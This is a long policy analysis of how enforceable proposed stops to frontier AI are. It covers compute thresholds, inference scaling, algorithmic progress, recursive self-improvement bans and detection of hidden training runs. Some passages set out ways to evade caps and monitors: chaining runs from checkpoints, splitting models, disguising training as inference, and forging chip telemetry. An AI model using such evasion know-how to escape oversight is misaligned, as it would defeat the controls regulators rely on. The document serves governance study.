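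In the October report, Ord wants regulators to test models with large inference budgets and perhaps to rely more on capability tests. He says the code of practice for the EU's AI Act already requires developers to account for inference compute. Both versions suggest a second, lower threshold for models that have had post-training for long reasoning, for example 10^24 FLOP instead of 10^26. Ord worries that this would complicate the rules. The lower threshold would not change MIRI's draft, whose limit for new models is already that low.

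In February Ord had also rejected adding inference to the training total. He argued that existing thresholds identify dangerous objects, whereas a combined threshold would depend on how people use them. This is a serious problem for a stop demand, because the same downloaded file would be legal for a student who asks it short questions but illegal for a company that runs it for a month.

### How much of a training limit survives?

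Ruiloba Portilla replied to Ord in August 2026. His research was for a MIRI fellowship and does not necessarily represent MIRI's views. He collected public test results and grouped them by training compute and by the number of tokens the models wrote. He found that returns to inference diminished in every period he examined, and that beyond some point extra tokens stopped helping. Models trained with more compute scored higher at any given number of tokens. He concluded that training thresholds remain useful because training still limits what inference can achieve.

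Ruiloba Portilla calculates that saving one order of magnitude of training compute takes about 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference compute, or 25 times as many tokens. One order of magnitude of inference is therefore worth 1 ÷ 1.4, or about 0.7, orders of magnitude of training, which is Ord's rule. The token counts he gives for one science test, 1.6 million and 111,300, differ by a factor of only 14, which would make inference an even better substitute. He and Ord disagree about whether a small model can make good use of 10,000 times as much inference, and Ruiloba Portilla is probably right that most small models cannot do so by writing one longer answer.

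He also compared two OpenAI models released on the same day, the larger of which used about nine times as much training compute. The larger model gained 5.15 times as much from additional tokens on a test of scientific programming, but the smaller one gained more on a test of agents that deal with customers. He suggests that training matters most for long, difficult tasks, which are also the ones that worry people who want to stop superintelligence. AISI's finding that newer models make better use of large budgets also suggests this, though those models were built with better methods as well as more compute.

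But Ruiloba Portilla acknowledges that his reply leaves out making many attempts and selecting among them, and it also does not examine teams of agents. Wang and colleagues used these methods to bring a 27-billion-parameter model level with a much stronger one on some tasks. Ruiloba Portilla's data are also sparse and come mostly from science and mathematics tests. The maximum useful number of tokens has generally grown over time, so today's plateau may not last.

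He takes Ord's second argument more seriously. Developers increasingly train smaller models on more data, so it takes even less compute to write reasoning examples for the next model. He estimates that models shrink by about 42% a year relative to the size that would best use their training compute. Public data cannot show whether companies are already running the full cycle.

A government could account for extra inference by setting its training limit lower. Suppose it wants to keep everyone below the performance of an ordinary model trained with 10^25 FLOP, and expects people to use up to 100 times the normal inference. By Ord's rule, the extra inference has the same effect as 1.4 orders of magnitude more training compute, so the training limit would have to be about 25 times lower, or 4 × 10^23 FLOP. That is stricter than MIRI's limit for new models, and it would not affect models that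 people had already trained.

### The "Inference Gap" proposals

Caparelli Piochi, in *The Inference Gap*, a paper for a 2026 machine-learning conference, calls for rules on how companies run their models. He argues that a model below a training threshold can match the best ones if it reasons for long enough, and uses DeepSeek-R1 as his example. R1 was also trained with reinforcement learning, so it is better evidence of the weakness of pre-training limits than of the effect of inference alone. He makes a stronger case that a safety test with a small inference budget cannot show a regulator what the model will do with a larger one. He also warns that companies often hide a model's reasoning from auditors, and that even visible reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

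He proposes three additions to the code of practice for the EU's AI Act:

- Companies would declare the most reasoning that a customer can request in a single call to the model.
- Evaluators would test for dangerous capabilities at that maximum.
- Companies would keep records of the full reasoning in high-risk uses and show them to auditors on request.

None of these would stop anyone from using a model, but the second would help with any demand that depends on capability. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds at 5% of hacking tasks with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. Under the Sanders-Casar Act, courts could easily disagree about whether that model has the forbidden ability to hack into computers, unless the law specified how much inference the test should allow.

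The first proposal has a large gap of its own, because a declared limit per call would not restrict the number of calls or agents. Caparelli Piochi recognises that an agent may call a model hundreds of times during one task. OpenAI could have given every Navier–Stokes agent a modest per-call limit and still run 10,000 of them. For open-weight models, he suggests only that developers publish the information, since they cannot control how others run the model.

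The tools for extending limits to inference partly exist. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) examined 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference and found that companies already use the underlying technology for 15 of them. These work best when the company running the model cooperates. Ansari judged none of them adequate against a government that runs a model itself and wants to hide what it is doing.

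## Can a stop reach algorithmic research?

Limits on training and inference both restrict the amount of arithmetic, but researchers keep finding ways to get more out of the same amount. If training becomes more efficient by a factor g each year, a fixed cap of C FLOP allows more and more:

Effective compute after t years = C × g^t

If algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of g = 3 each year, then after two years a cap of 10^24 FLOP allows what would have taken 9 × 10^24 FLOP when the cap was set. How long a cap stays useful therefore depends heavily on g, and published estimates of g range from less than 2 to about 60.

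### How fast do training methods improve?

The commonly cited threefold rate goes back to *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), a study from Epoch AI. It compared more than 200 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the training compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, a gain of 2.8 times a year. For image recognition, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a halving every nine months, though the 95% interval runs from 4 to 25 months. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also estimates a gain of about 3 times a year, based on the falling price of running open models at a given benchmark score, after dividing out the effect of cheaper hardware.

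Other recent estimates are much higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Its main method gives a rate of about 6, according to the list of estimates in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the least training compute anyone had used to reach each of a series of capability levels. On a weighted average, that amount halved every two months. In Epoch AI's newsletter, one researcher gives a best guess of 10 for algorithms, data and post-training together, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50, but adds that the guess might be different on another day.

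Poor data explains some of this disagreement. Companies rarely disclose their training compute, and Ho and colleagues falsely assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given date. The researcher Parker Whitfill argues that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower.

The estimates also measure different things. If analysts count only the student model's training, distillation looks like a huge gain in efficiency. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's abilities and took 3% of the compute. Distillation helps developers match the best existing model but does not by itself let them surpass it. At a sixtyfold rate, small developers could soon reproduce the models of 2026 under almost any cap, but that rate is a poor guide to how soon they could surpass them.

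Much of the remaining gain may come from better data, such as carefully filtered web text and problems written for training. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimates progress at only a factor of about 1.6 a year when the data and model size stay fixed. The table applies the main estimates to a cap of 10^24 FLOP. The last column shows how long it would be before training under the cap could achieve what once required 10^25 FLOP, the threshold in PauseAI's proposal and the Sanders-Casar Act.

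| What the estimate measures | g | Worth of the cap after two years (FLOP) | Time until it is worth 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training with data and model size fixed | 1.6 | 2.6 × 10^24 | 4.9 years |
| Pre-training, 2012 to 2023 | 3 | 9 × 10^24 | 2.1 years |
| Scores on combined benchmarks | 6 | 3.6 × 10^25 | 1.3 years |
| Algorithms, data and post-training together | 10 | 10^26 | 1 year |
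| Catching up with existing models | 60 | 3.6 × 10^27 | 7 months |

### Gains that appear only at large scale

All these calculations assume that a new method helps a small training run as much as a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that this is often wrong. They wanted to know which inventions had produced the gain of about 22,000-fold that Ho and colleagues measured for 2012 to 2023. They removed the improvements from a small modern language model one at a time and measured how much more computation it then needed to reach the same error. Most of the improvements cut the computation needed by less than a factor of two. All the tested improvements together, including the switch from the older LSTM design to the transformer, made training 7.9 times more efficient. Even with generous allowances for better data and other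 changes they could not test, the total gain at this scale was less than 100-fold.

They then trained LSTMs and transformers of increasing size and found that the transformer's advantage grew. It was about eightfold at a modest level of accuracy and 29-fold at a higher one. Extending the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical size for a notable model in 2023, gives three factors:

- 352 from the switch to transformers
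- 3.7 from a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of data
- 2.6 from everything else they tested.

These factors multiply to about 3,400, or 2.1 times a year, and the two largest increase with scale. Much of what had looked like a steady stream of discoveries may therefore have come from developers applying ever more computation to a design published in 2017.

A cap would cut off that source of progress. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* calculates that for training runs fixed at 10^18 FLOP, efficiency doubled only about every 13 months, a factor of 1.9 a year, and that nearly all of this gain came from the transformer. MIRI's cap is a million times higher, so this rate does not directly apply to it. But g is probably lower under a fixed cap than when measured on models that kept growing. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on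 compute, including regulatory ones, "may substantially slow AI algorithmic progress".

Their work also raises a practical problem for any agency that adjusts a cap to keep effective compute constant. A series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers becomes 63% more efficient each year when measured against LSTMs, but its advantage over ordinary transformers of the same scale stays at a factor of two. An agency that used LSTMs as the baseline would keep lowering the cap even though the algorithms were not improving.

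The evidence is thin, however. The largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and the results are extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude, which Epoch AI calls heroic. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on training data and did not study reinforcement learning. Scale also cannot easily explain recent progress, since models have improved over the past year with little growth in training compute. Better data is a more likely cause, and a cap on training runs would do little to stop people from improving data.

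### How many inventions would a cap have prevented?

Researchers need chips to find and test new methods, so a cap might also slow discovery. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined 36 innovations in pre-training that Meta used for Llama 3 or DeepSeek used for DeepSeek-V3. For each, Barnett went back to the original paper, added up the computation in all its reported experiments, and noted the speed of the hardware. Some examples:

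| Innovation | Purpose | Computation (FLOP) | Hardware speed (trillion FLOP per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding, 2016 | Splits text into tokens | 9 × 10^18 | 23 |
| Transformer, 2017 | Relates each token to the others | 4 × 10^19 | 85 |
| RMSNorm, 2019 | Keeps training stable | 1.4 × 10^20 | 149 |
| ZeRO, 2020 | Spreads training across many chips | Negligible | 50,000 |
| FlashAttention, 2022 | Uses a chip's memory better | 6.2 × 10^20 | 2,540 |

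One H100 performs about 1,000 trillion FLOP per second, so everything in the table except ZeRO would have fitted on three H100s. The transformer's inventors used one machine with eight older chips. All their experiments together used 1/250 of the computation that would require approval for a single run under MIRI's draft.

Barnett then asked how many of the 36 innovations would have been possible under a strict cap. A cap at the amount of computation OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019 would have allowed about half, and a cap of eight H100s would also have allowed about half. A quarter took almost no computation, because they are faster ways to do the same mathematics and can be checked without a full training run, although some need many chips. Barnett concluded that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls on chips probably won't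 do so in rival countries either.

Barnett counted a small adjustment and the transformer as one innovation each, so half of the innovations need not be half of the progress. If Gundlach and colleagues are right about the transformer, a cap that did not block it would have preserved most of the efficiency gain, although people would have needed large runs to benefit fully.

The published figures leave out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, so each invention took more compute than they show. But researchers under a cap would save compute by stopping unpromising experiments early and looking for ideas that need few chips. The study covers only pre-training methods that developers of open models have described.

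Algorithmic research is also using more computation. Among innovations that needed a significant amount, the total per innovation grew about 2.5 times a year. If that continued, the median innovation of 2028 would take 10^24 FLOP, and the median hardware would be about 1,000 H100s. Barnett thinks caps at these levels might slow research. But these totals cover all the experiments in a paper, and a team could spread 10^24 FLOP over a hundred runs that each stay within MIRI's training limit.

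A stop that ended large runs but let companies keep their chips would free those chips for experiments. One run of 10^26 FLOP uses as much computation as 10,000 runs of 10^22 FLOP. Still, Denain and Wu estimate that giving up the final runs behind its released models would have let OpenAI spend only about a tenth more on compute for other research in 2024.

### Chips or researchers?

Experiments take so much of the leading companies' computing power that limiting their chips might slow research even if limiting their largest training runs does not. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats experimental compute as one of several possible bottlenecks, along with human labour, data, and the computation needed to train and run models. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".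 A company that cannot run large tests may therefore not find out which of its ideas work.

Economists describe this question with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If researchers can easily replace chips, a company with a fixed number of chips can speed up by hiring. If the elasticity is zero, the two are like bicycle frames and wheels, and extra researchers achieve nothing without extra chips:

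Research progress = the smaller of (researchers ÷ a) and (chips ÷ b)

Here a and b are the amounts of each that one unit of progress requires.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses data on AI companies to estimate the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computation, with opposite results from two models. In the basic model, they are strong substitutes. The second model accounts for the growing size of experiments on the latest systems, and its estimate is about zero. The data on research compute and wages are too limited to settle which model is right.

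Whether labour can substitute for chips is especially important if AI systems do the research, because a company could then add thousands of researchers by running more copies. If the two are good substitutes, a company banned from large training runs could make up for them with more automated work. If they are not, it would soon run out of useful experiments. The copies need chips too, so a limit on total hardware would restrict both the automated researchers and their experiments.

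A related measure is the return to research, usually written r. Doubling cumulative research effort multiplies efficiency by 2^r. If r is above 1, each improvement in AI researchers could produce a larger one, and progress could accelerate without more chips. If r is below 1, the process slows down. Estimates fall on both sides of 1. Most are based on the assumption that efficiency triples each year, and a faster rate would raise r. But they also include gains that came from larger training runs rather than research, and correcting that would lower r. Epoch AI's newsletter leans towards the view that bottlenecks are strong, though not strong enough to rule out an explosive acceleration.

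### How much does AI already speed up AI research?

The best evidence on automated research comes from inside one company, Anthropic. A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff studied the company's research between 12 August and 29 October 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) presents the main findings, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the method. The team interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal figures on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free.

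METR started with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. From all its evidence, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but said that 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising.

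METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of it. On a simple reading, a ban on all AI assistance would have left Anthropic with the other 20% of the extra speed, cutting its pace from 2 times the earlier pace to 1.2 times, or by 40%. At the low end of METR's range, 1.3 times, the same calculation gives a cut of 18%.

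Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress. METR also did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague reviewed that person's work. The public evidence on its own is weaker. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that anyone who looks only at released models could argue that progress jumped once, when Mythos was released, and that its rate has not otherwise changed.

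Other evidence supports the same conclusion. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that if the code was of equal quality, coding agents alone had more than doubled what each researcher could achieve, though some colleagues disagree. If chips are the bottleneck, more output per researcher does not speed up progress by the same factor. METR's finding is some evidence against a severe bottleneck, because progress accelerated while training compute grew no faster than before. But compute was still growing, so the finding does not show what would happen if it were capped.

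### What would a ban on self-improvement have to define?

A ban on recursive self-improvement could depend on what AI systems do or on how fast a company's models improve. The bills and the lawsuit that target self-improvement mostly take the first approach, referring to autonomous or automated research. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training, although researchers at Anthropic saw "signs of life". Under a law that prohibited only fully autonomous research, Anthropic could apparently have kept most of the acceleration that METR attributed to AI.

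Anthropic's safety policy takes the second approach. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the policy's test for "dramatic acceleration". Progress must have reached, or Anthropic must expect it to reach, twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that the cause is automated research rather than more compute or other inputs. This test covers a company that keeps a person nominally in charge of every experiment, whereas a rule about autonomy could miss such a company.

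But the test needs a baseline, a measure of progress and a judgement about what would have happened without AI, and well-informed people can disagree about all three. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of Anthropic's report was less certain, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In November Anthropic told investors that it might imminently meet the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic had already met it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had crossed an early warning threshold, but agrees with the company that they posed little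 risk of catastrophe.

A company can use a threshold like this to decide when to take more precautions. It would work badly as the boundary of a crime, because switching between reasonable statistical methods could move the result from 1.1 to 2.9. Measuring it is also slow. METR needed eleven weeks with the company's cooperation, and the company might train another generation of models before a prosecutor could repeat the work.

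A workable ban would probably have to prohibit specific activities. Congress could bar AI agents from starting training runs above a certain size, changing a successor's training code or choosing its training data unless a person has reviewed the decision. Inspectors could check computer logs for these actions. Legislators would still have to decide how long a real review takes, whether helping to build a smaller model counts as building a successor, and whether better tools for running an existing model count as self-improvement. They could use a measure of overall acceleration as a warning that the list of activities was out of date.

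### The case for prohibiting research directly

Barnett concluded in 2025 that governments would probably need to combine caps with legal restrictions on research. Without such restrictions, governments would have to keep lowering the cap. At g = 10, a cap of 10^24 FLOP would have to fall to 10^22 within two years. Governments can also seize an illegal cluster, but they cannot recall a better training method once it has leaked, and everyone with a copy can use it for as long as the stop lasts.

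The strength of the case depends heavily on g. If efficiency under a fixed cap grows by a factor of only 1.6 a year, a cap with a reasonable margin could last several years without any limit on research. At a factor of 10 a year, it would be out of date soon after the negotiations ended. Scher and colleagues want to hold back superintelligence for potentially decades, and over ten years even a rate of 1.6 would make the compute allowed under their cap 110 times as effective.

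Deciding which research to control is hard, and MIRI's draft leaves much of that boundary to a technical body. If most progress comes from better data, a ban on new algorithms would miss the main cause. Extending the ban to data would bring in people who filter web pages, write mathematics problems or build practice environments for agents, often for other purposes. A test based on how much a method improves efficiency would be hard to apply, because some methods show their full value only at large scale. Neither the inventor nor an inspector could tell from a small experiment whether such work was forbidden. Other methods, such as FlashAttention, save time and energy without reducing the FLOP count, so they give developers an advantage under a limit on hardware but not under a limit on FLOP.

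A ban could also harm safety research. Reinforcement learning from human feedback began largely as a way to make AI systems follow people's intentions, and it helped turn language models into successful products. A strict ban would have stopped it. An exemption for safety would preserve such work but would encourage companies to label their other research as safety work. Inspectors might struggle to tell the difference even with good access. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that part of the assessment midway.

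In the United States, a ban on publishing research would face constitutional objections that a ban on training runs would not. In 1979 the government persuaded a judge to stop a magazine, The Progressive, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case several months later, after similar information appeared elsewhere. In the 1990s the government required a licence to publish strong encryption software online, and a mathematician, Daniel Bernstein, sued. A panel of appeal judges ruled in 1999 that computer source code was protected speech. The court then withdrew the decision for a rehearing, and the government relaxed its rules before there was a final ruling. Neither case settled the law, but they suggest that Congress would face less legal risk in regulating experiments, funding or the use of AI agents than in regulating papers.

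Limits on publication, which PauseAI has suggested, would also restrict the wrong people. Leading companies already keep their best methods to themselves. Anthropic said it removed evidence from METR's assessment to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. A ban would barely affect such a company, but it would stop universities and developers of open models from publishing, and they publish most of what outsiders know. It could slow weaker competitors while making it harder for the public to see how fast the leaders were advancing.

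Enforcement would be easiest where research is most expensive. Researchers developed the transformer on eight chips, and nobody could reliably find another group of chips that small. A large company, however, has thousands of employees who might report a violation, and it must pay for salaries, data and large amounts of computing power to continue its research. A ban that stopped only such companies could still slow progress considerably. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, a small group that broke the rules would also gain less from its discoveries, because it could not apply them at scale. The greater risk would be a government that protected a secret programme and had the chips to use its results.

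### What happened when governments restricted other research?

FLI's 2023 letter argued that society had paused other dangerous technologies before, citing human cloning, changes to the human germline (genes people pass on to their children), gain-of-function research and eugenics. These restrictions had mixed results.

Human cloning is the most encouraging example. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, many countries have banned the cloning of people, and nobody has confirmed the birth of a cloned human. But the bans faced little resistance, because few people wanted a cloned child, no company stood to make billions from one, and research on cloning animals could continue.

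The norm against germline editing failed at least once. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited as embryos. A court sentenced him to three years in prison the following year, and his example did not lead many others to do the same. But the experiment came to light only after the children had been born. If an AI method came to light only after it had been developed, it would be too late to prevent others from copying it.

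Gain-of-function research gives organisms new abilities, such as a virus that spreads more easily. In October 2014 the US government paused new funding for some of these experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS. It soon allowed several projects to resume, and in December 2017 it replaced the pause with a new review system. Scientists argued throughout about which experiments the term covered. The pause applied only to federal funding, which matters less in AI because private companies pay for most of the leading research.

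Biologists achieved a better result with a voluntary pause in 1974. They stopped certain experiments that combined the DNA of different organisms, met at Asilomar in California the next year, and replaced the pause with safety rules. Their pause had three advantages that a long halt to AI research would lack: the field was small, the scientists had asked for the restrictions themselves, and they had to wait only a few months.

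The Biological Weapons Convention shows how a ban can fail when a powerful government wants to break it. The treaty took effect in 1975 and prohibits the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it does not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union signed it but secretly ran a huge weapons programme. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after one of its senior scientists defected in 1989. By contrast, MIRI's draft gives inspectors a central role, though they could monitor chips much more easily than algorithmic research.

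Supporters of a stop also compare AI with nuclear weapons. American law has treated information about weapon design as secret since 1946, yet the Soviet Union tested a bomb three years later, with help from spies. Governments have since slowed the spread of nuclear weapons largely by controlling enriched uranium and plutonium, because a design is useless without them. Controlling chips could work the same way for AI, but only while training a dangerous model takes many of them. At g = 10, a project that needs 1,000 chips today would need 10 in two years.

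## What could a developer still do under each kind of stop?

The main kinds of stop are easiest to compare by applying them to the same company. This company is hypothetical, and the comparison rests on these assumptions:

- Its finished model took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train across all stages and uses 200 billion parameters for each token. The company keeps the parameters private.
- It has 100,000 H100 chips. Half serve customers, and half do training and experiments.
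- Each research chip performs 400 trillion FLOP per second, as Meta's did. Together the research chips could repeat the model's training in 29 days. In two years they could do 25 times as much, or 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP.
- Its longest possible training run lasts six months and uses 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP.
- Better methods triple effective compute every year, unless the law stops the research.
- Each rule lasts two years with the same numbers, and the company obeys it.

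The table's third column shows how much computation today's methods would need to match the largest run the company could finish by the end of the two years.

| Rule | Largest new run (FLOP) | Worth with today's methods (FLOP) | Further training of the existing model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of 10^25 FLOP on each run | 10^25 | 9 × 10^25 | Up to 10^25 FLOP at a time |
| Cap of 10^25 FLOP on each model's total | 10^25 | 9 × 10^25 | None |
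| Ban on a capability | 3.2 × 10^26 | 1.6 × 10^27 | Allowed below the capability limit |
| Freeze on new data centres | 3.2 × 10^26 | 1.6 × 10^27 | Allowed |
| Combined limit on training, chips and research | 10^24 | 10^24 | Up to 10^23 FLOP at a time, with approval |

All five rules would let the company keep running its existing model on the first day. If the serving chips run at a tenth of their top speed, they can generate about a trillion tokens a day.

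### Two caps on training

Under the cap on each run, the company could train a new model in six days and more than 100 in two years. For the first year and a half, each would be trained with less effective compute than the existing model. After that, new models would start to overtake it. If methods improved tenfold a year, they would start to do so after about eight months.

This cap could be almost useless, depending on how it defines a "run." If the company may start another run from a saved copy, five runs in a row would match the existing model's training within a month. Only a cap on the total across runs would prevent this.

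The existing model is already at five times the cumulative limit. On a strict reading, the company could not train it any further, even to fix a safety flaw, and would have to rely on filters and written instructions. If the count started on the day the law took effect, the company could add up to 10^25 FLOP, a fifth of the compute used in the original training.

The company would probably also use the old model to write training examples for new ones. Writing 100 billion tokens takes about 4 × 10^22 FLOP, less than half a percent of the cap. But if the old model's training compute counts toward a new model's total, the new model would be over the cap from the start. The company could also train ten specialist models with 10^25 FLOP each and send every question to the most suitable one. A cap on each model would allow this, but a cap on each system might not.

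### A ban on a capability

This rule forbids anyone to develop, keep or run an AI system that can finish a month-long AI research project without human help. The existing model cannot do this when the rule takes effect.

The company could start a six-month run using six times as much computation as its last model if it expected the result to stay below the limit. It could test saved copies during the run, but if it tested weekly, it would add 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP between tests, more than the per-run cap allows for an entire model. If the law punished only companies that knowingly kept a forbidden system, the company could continue until a test failed and then delete the model. If the law also punished recklessness, its lawyers might tell it to stop much earlier.

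The old model could also cross the threshold without further training. In the second year, the company's engineers might build it better research tools or let it work for longer, until it could finish the month-long project. If the law applies to a model together with its tools, the company could comply by removing the tools. If it applies to any model that could do the project with suitable tools, the company would have to withdraw the model, which its customers rely on.

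### A freeze on new data centres

The freeze would still let the company train its six-month model, release it and have AI agents plan the next one. By the end of the two years, its best new model could be trained with 33 times as much effective compute as the existing one.

If the freeze covers only new buildings, the company could replace its chips with ones three times as fast and triple the size of its largest training run. Sanders's proposed moratorium would also forbid such upgrades. The company might still rent chips in another firm's existing data centre, or train at night on the chips that serve its customers, when fewer of them are online. The freeze would need a separate rule for half-finished data centres.

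### Training, chips and research together

The combined limit uses MIRI's numbers, keeps the chips under monitoring, prevents the company from adding more, and bans research on better training methods. The research chips could reach the limit of 10^24 FLOP for a new model in 14 hours. That is 2% of the compute used to train the existing model, so the company would have little commercial reason to train a new one except as a cheaper product.

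The company could train its existing model further, using up to 10^23 FLOP at a time, enough for 83 billion tokens. With so little training allowed, it could move most of its research chips to serving customers and roughly double the tokens it generates. It would mainly be running an old model. Many of its researchers could work on applications or safety, but those looking for better training methods would have to stop, and so would any AI agents doing the same work.

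Someone might break the research ban and leak better methods. If these tripled effective compute each year, the largest legal training run after two years would still have less than a fifth of the effective compute used to train the existing model. If they increased it tenfold each year, the run would have twice as much as the existing model.

### Which trigger works best?

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a system of chip controls that would prevent training above an agreed limit on computation. Co-author Joep Meindertsma represents PauseAI. The proposal uses a trigger based on computation partly because tests for dangerous abilities can only find the dangers testers think to look for. A limit on computation also restrains models whose dangers nobody has foreseen.

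Like MIRI, they would use capability tests to adjust the cap as methods improve. If a model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP matched the broad test scores that used to take 10^25, regulators would know to halve the cap, but only after somebody had trained the more efficient model.

Much of the proposal concerns ways to make chips enforce the limit. One is offline licensing, in which a chip stops or slows down after a set number of operations until its owner gets a new licence. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite an estimate that a version using software built into existing chips could be ready within a year, though a skilled owner might tamper with it. Another problem is that the chip would count every operation, whatever its purpose. If the hypothetical company divided a budget of 10^25 FLOP equally among 100,000 chips, each would get 10^20 FLOP, and a chip that only answered customers' questions would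 use this up in about 12 days. The regulator would have to renew the licence every 12 days or set a budget so large that it no longer prevented the training run.

A more ambitious version would seal each chip in a tamper-proof box with a small supervising processor, which would attach a "receipt" to each intermediate result recording all the computation behind it since training began. This would suit a cumulative cap very well, but the hardware does not exist yet and would take several years to develop. Al Ramiah and colleagues also consider limiting the connections between chips to prevent large clusters. They cite work in which Google DeepMind trained models with about a hundredth of the usual communication, which makes this approach less promising. They also suggest encrypting model parameters so that a company needs outside permission to release a model, but concede that this would not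 prevent misuse inside the company.

A capability trigger is tied more closely to the danger but, as MIRI objects, may apply too late. An activity trigger can apply before any dangerous model exists and doesn't require estimating how dangerous the next one will be, but the activity is hard to define. For example, if AI agents draw up 500 experiments overnight and a researcher approves the whole list in the morning, it is unclear whether a person or an AI system directed the research. A law could require a separate written reason for each experiment, but that would also slow down research unrelated to self-improvement.

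A proposal published online in September 2026 would base the limit on time. It borrows the term "breakout time" from the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, which aimed to keep the country at least a year from having enough material for a bomb. For AI, breakout time would be how long a skilled, well-funded team would need to get from the best permitted models to a dangerous one. The proposal counts a model as dangerous if it is capable of full recursive self-improvement or of carrying out biological attacks. It sets a target of two to three years, so that governments would probably still have a year to react if the estimate was too optimistic.

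This approach considers models and chips together, so a world with stronger models and fewer chips could have the same breakout time as one with weaker models and more chips. If somebody leaked a better training method, regulators could respond by lowering the permitted capability, cutting the number of chips each owner may hold, or ordering companies to delete their best models. The proposal would already require companies to delete GPT-6 and Anthropic's strongest models of the time.

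Cutting the number of chips would add less time than one might expect. If a dangerous model requires a fixed amount of effective compute in a run of fixed length, halving the chips delays it by the time that methods take to double in efficiency:

Extra breakout time in years = ln 2 ÷ ln g

Here g is the yearly gain from better methods. At g = 3, halving the company's chips would add about seven and a half months, and at g = 10 less than four. Deleting the existing model would achieve little without a limit on training, because the company could train it again in 29 days. Even with a limit, deletion cannot set anyone back further than the best open-weight models, which are six to eight months behind the leaders, according to the proposal.

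Breakout time is closer to what governments need to know than a FLOP count or a test score, but it is hard to measure. Inspectors in Iran could weigh enriched uranium and count centrifuges, whereas estimates of g for AI differ enormously. Regulators could use breakout time to decide how strict a cap should be, but companies would still need a numerical cap they could follow.

### Can inspectors tell training from inference?

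Every rule that limits training but permits inference depends on telling the two apart when they run on the same chips. In a large training run, the chips repeatedly calculate at high power, exchange results at lower power and update the model, typically about once a second. Chips that answer customers receive a changing mix of requests and have no such regular cycle.

Three studies from 2026 used these differences, with good results when the operator did not try to hide:

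| Study | What it measured | Evidence | Result without concealment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Power, memory use and other readings built into the chip | 1,404 runs on nine types of chip | 98.2% accuracy |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current in the power cable of one chip | 930 recordings on one H200 | 97% accuracy |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Power used by a whole data centre | Simulated data | At least 96% of training runs detected |

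Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, also tried to defeat their own detector by mixing training with inference, imitating cryptocurrency mining and finally designing disguises around its known weaknesses. The detector identified 43 to 87% of the attempts in this last group when the disguise was new to it. It caught nearly all attempts to disguise training spread across several chips, the kind that matters most for large models. But the chip's owner controls the software that reports the readings, so the method needs new safeguards against forged data.

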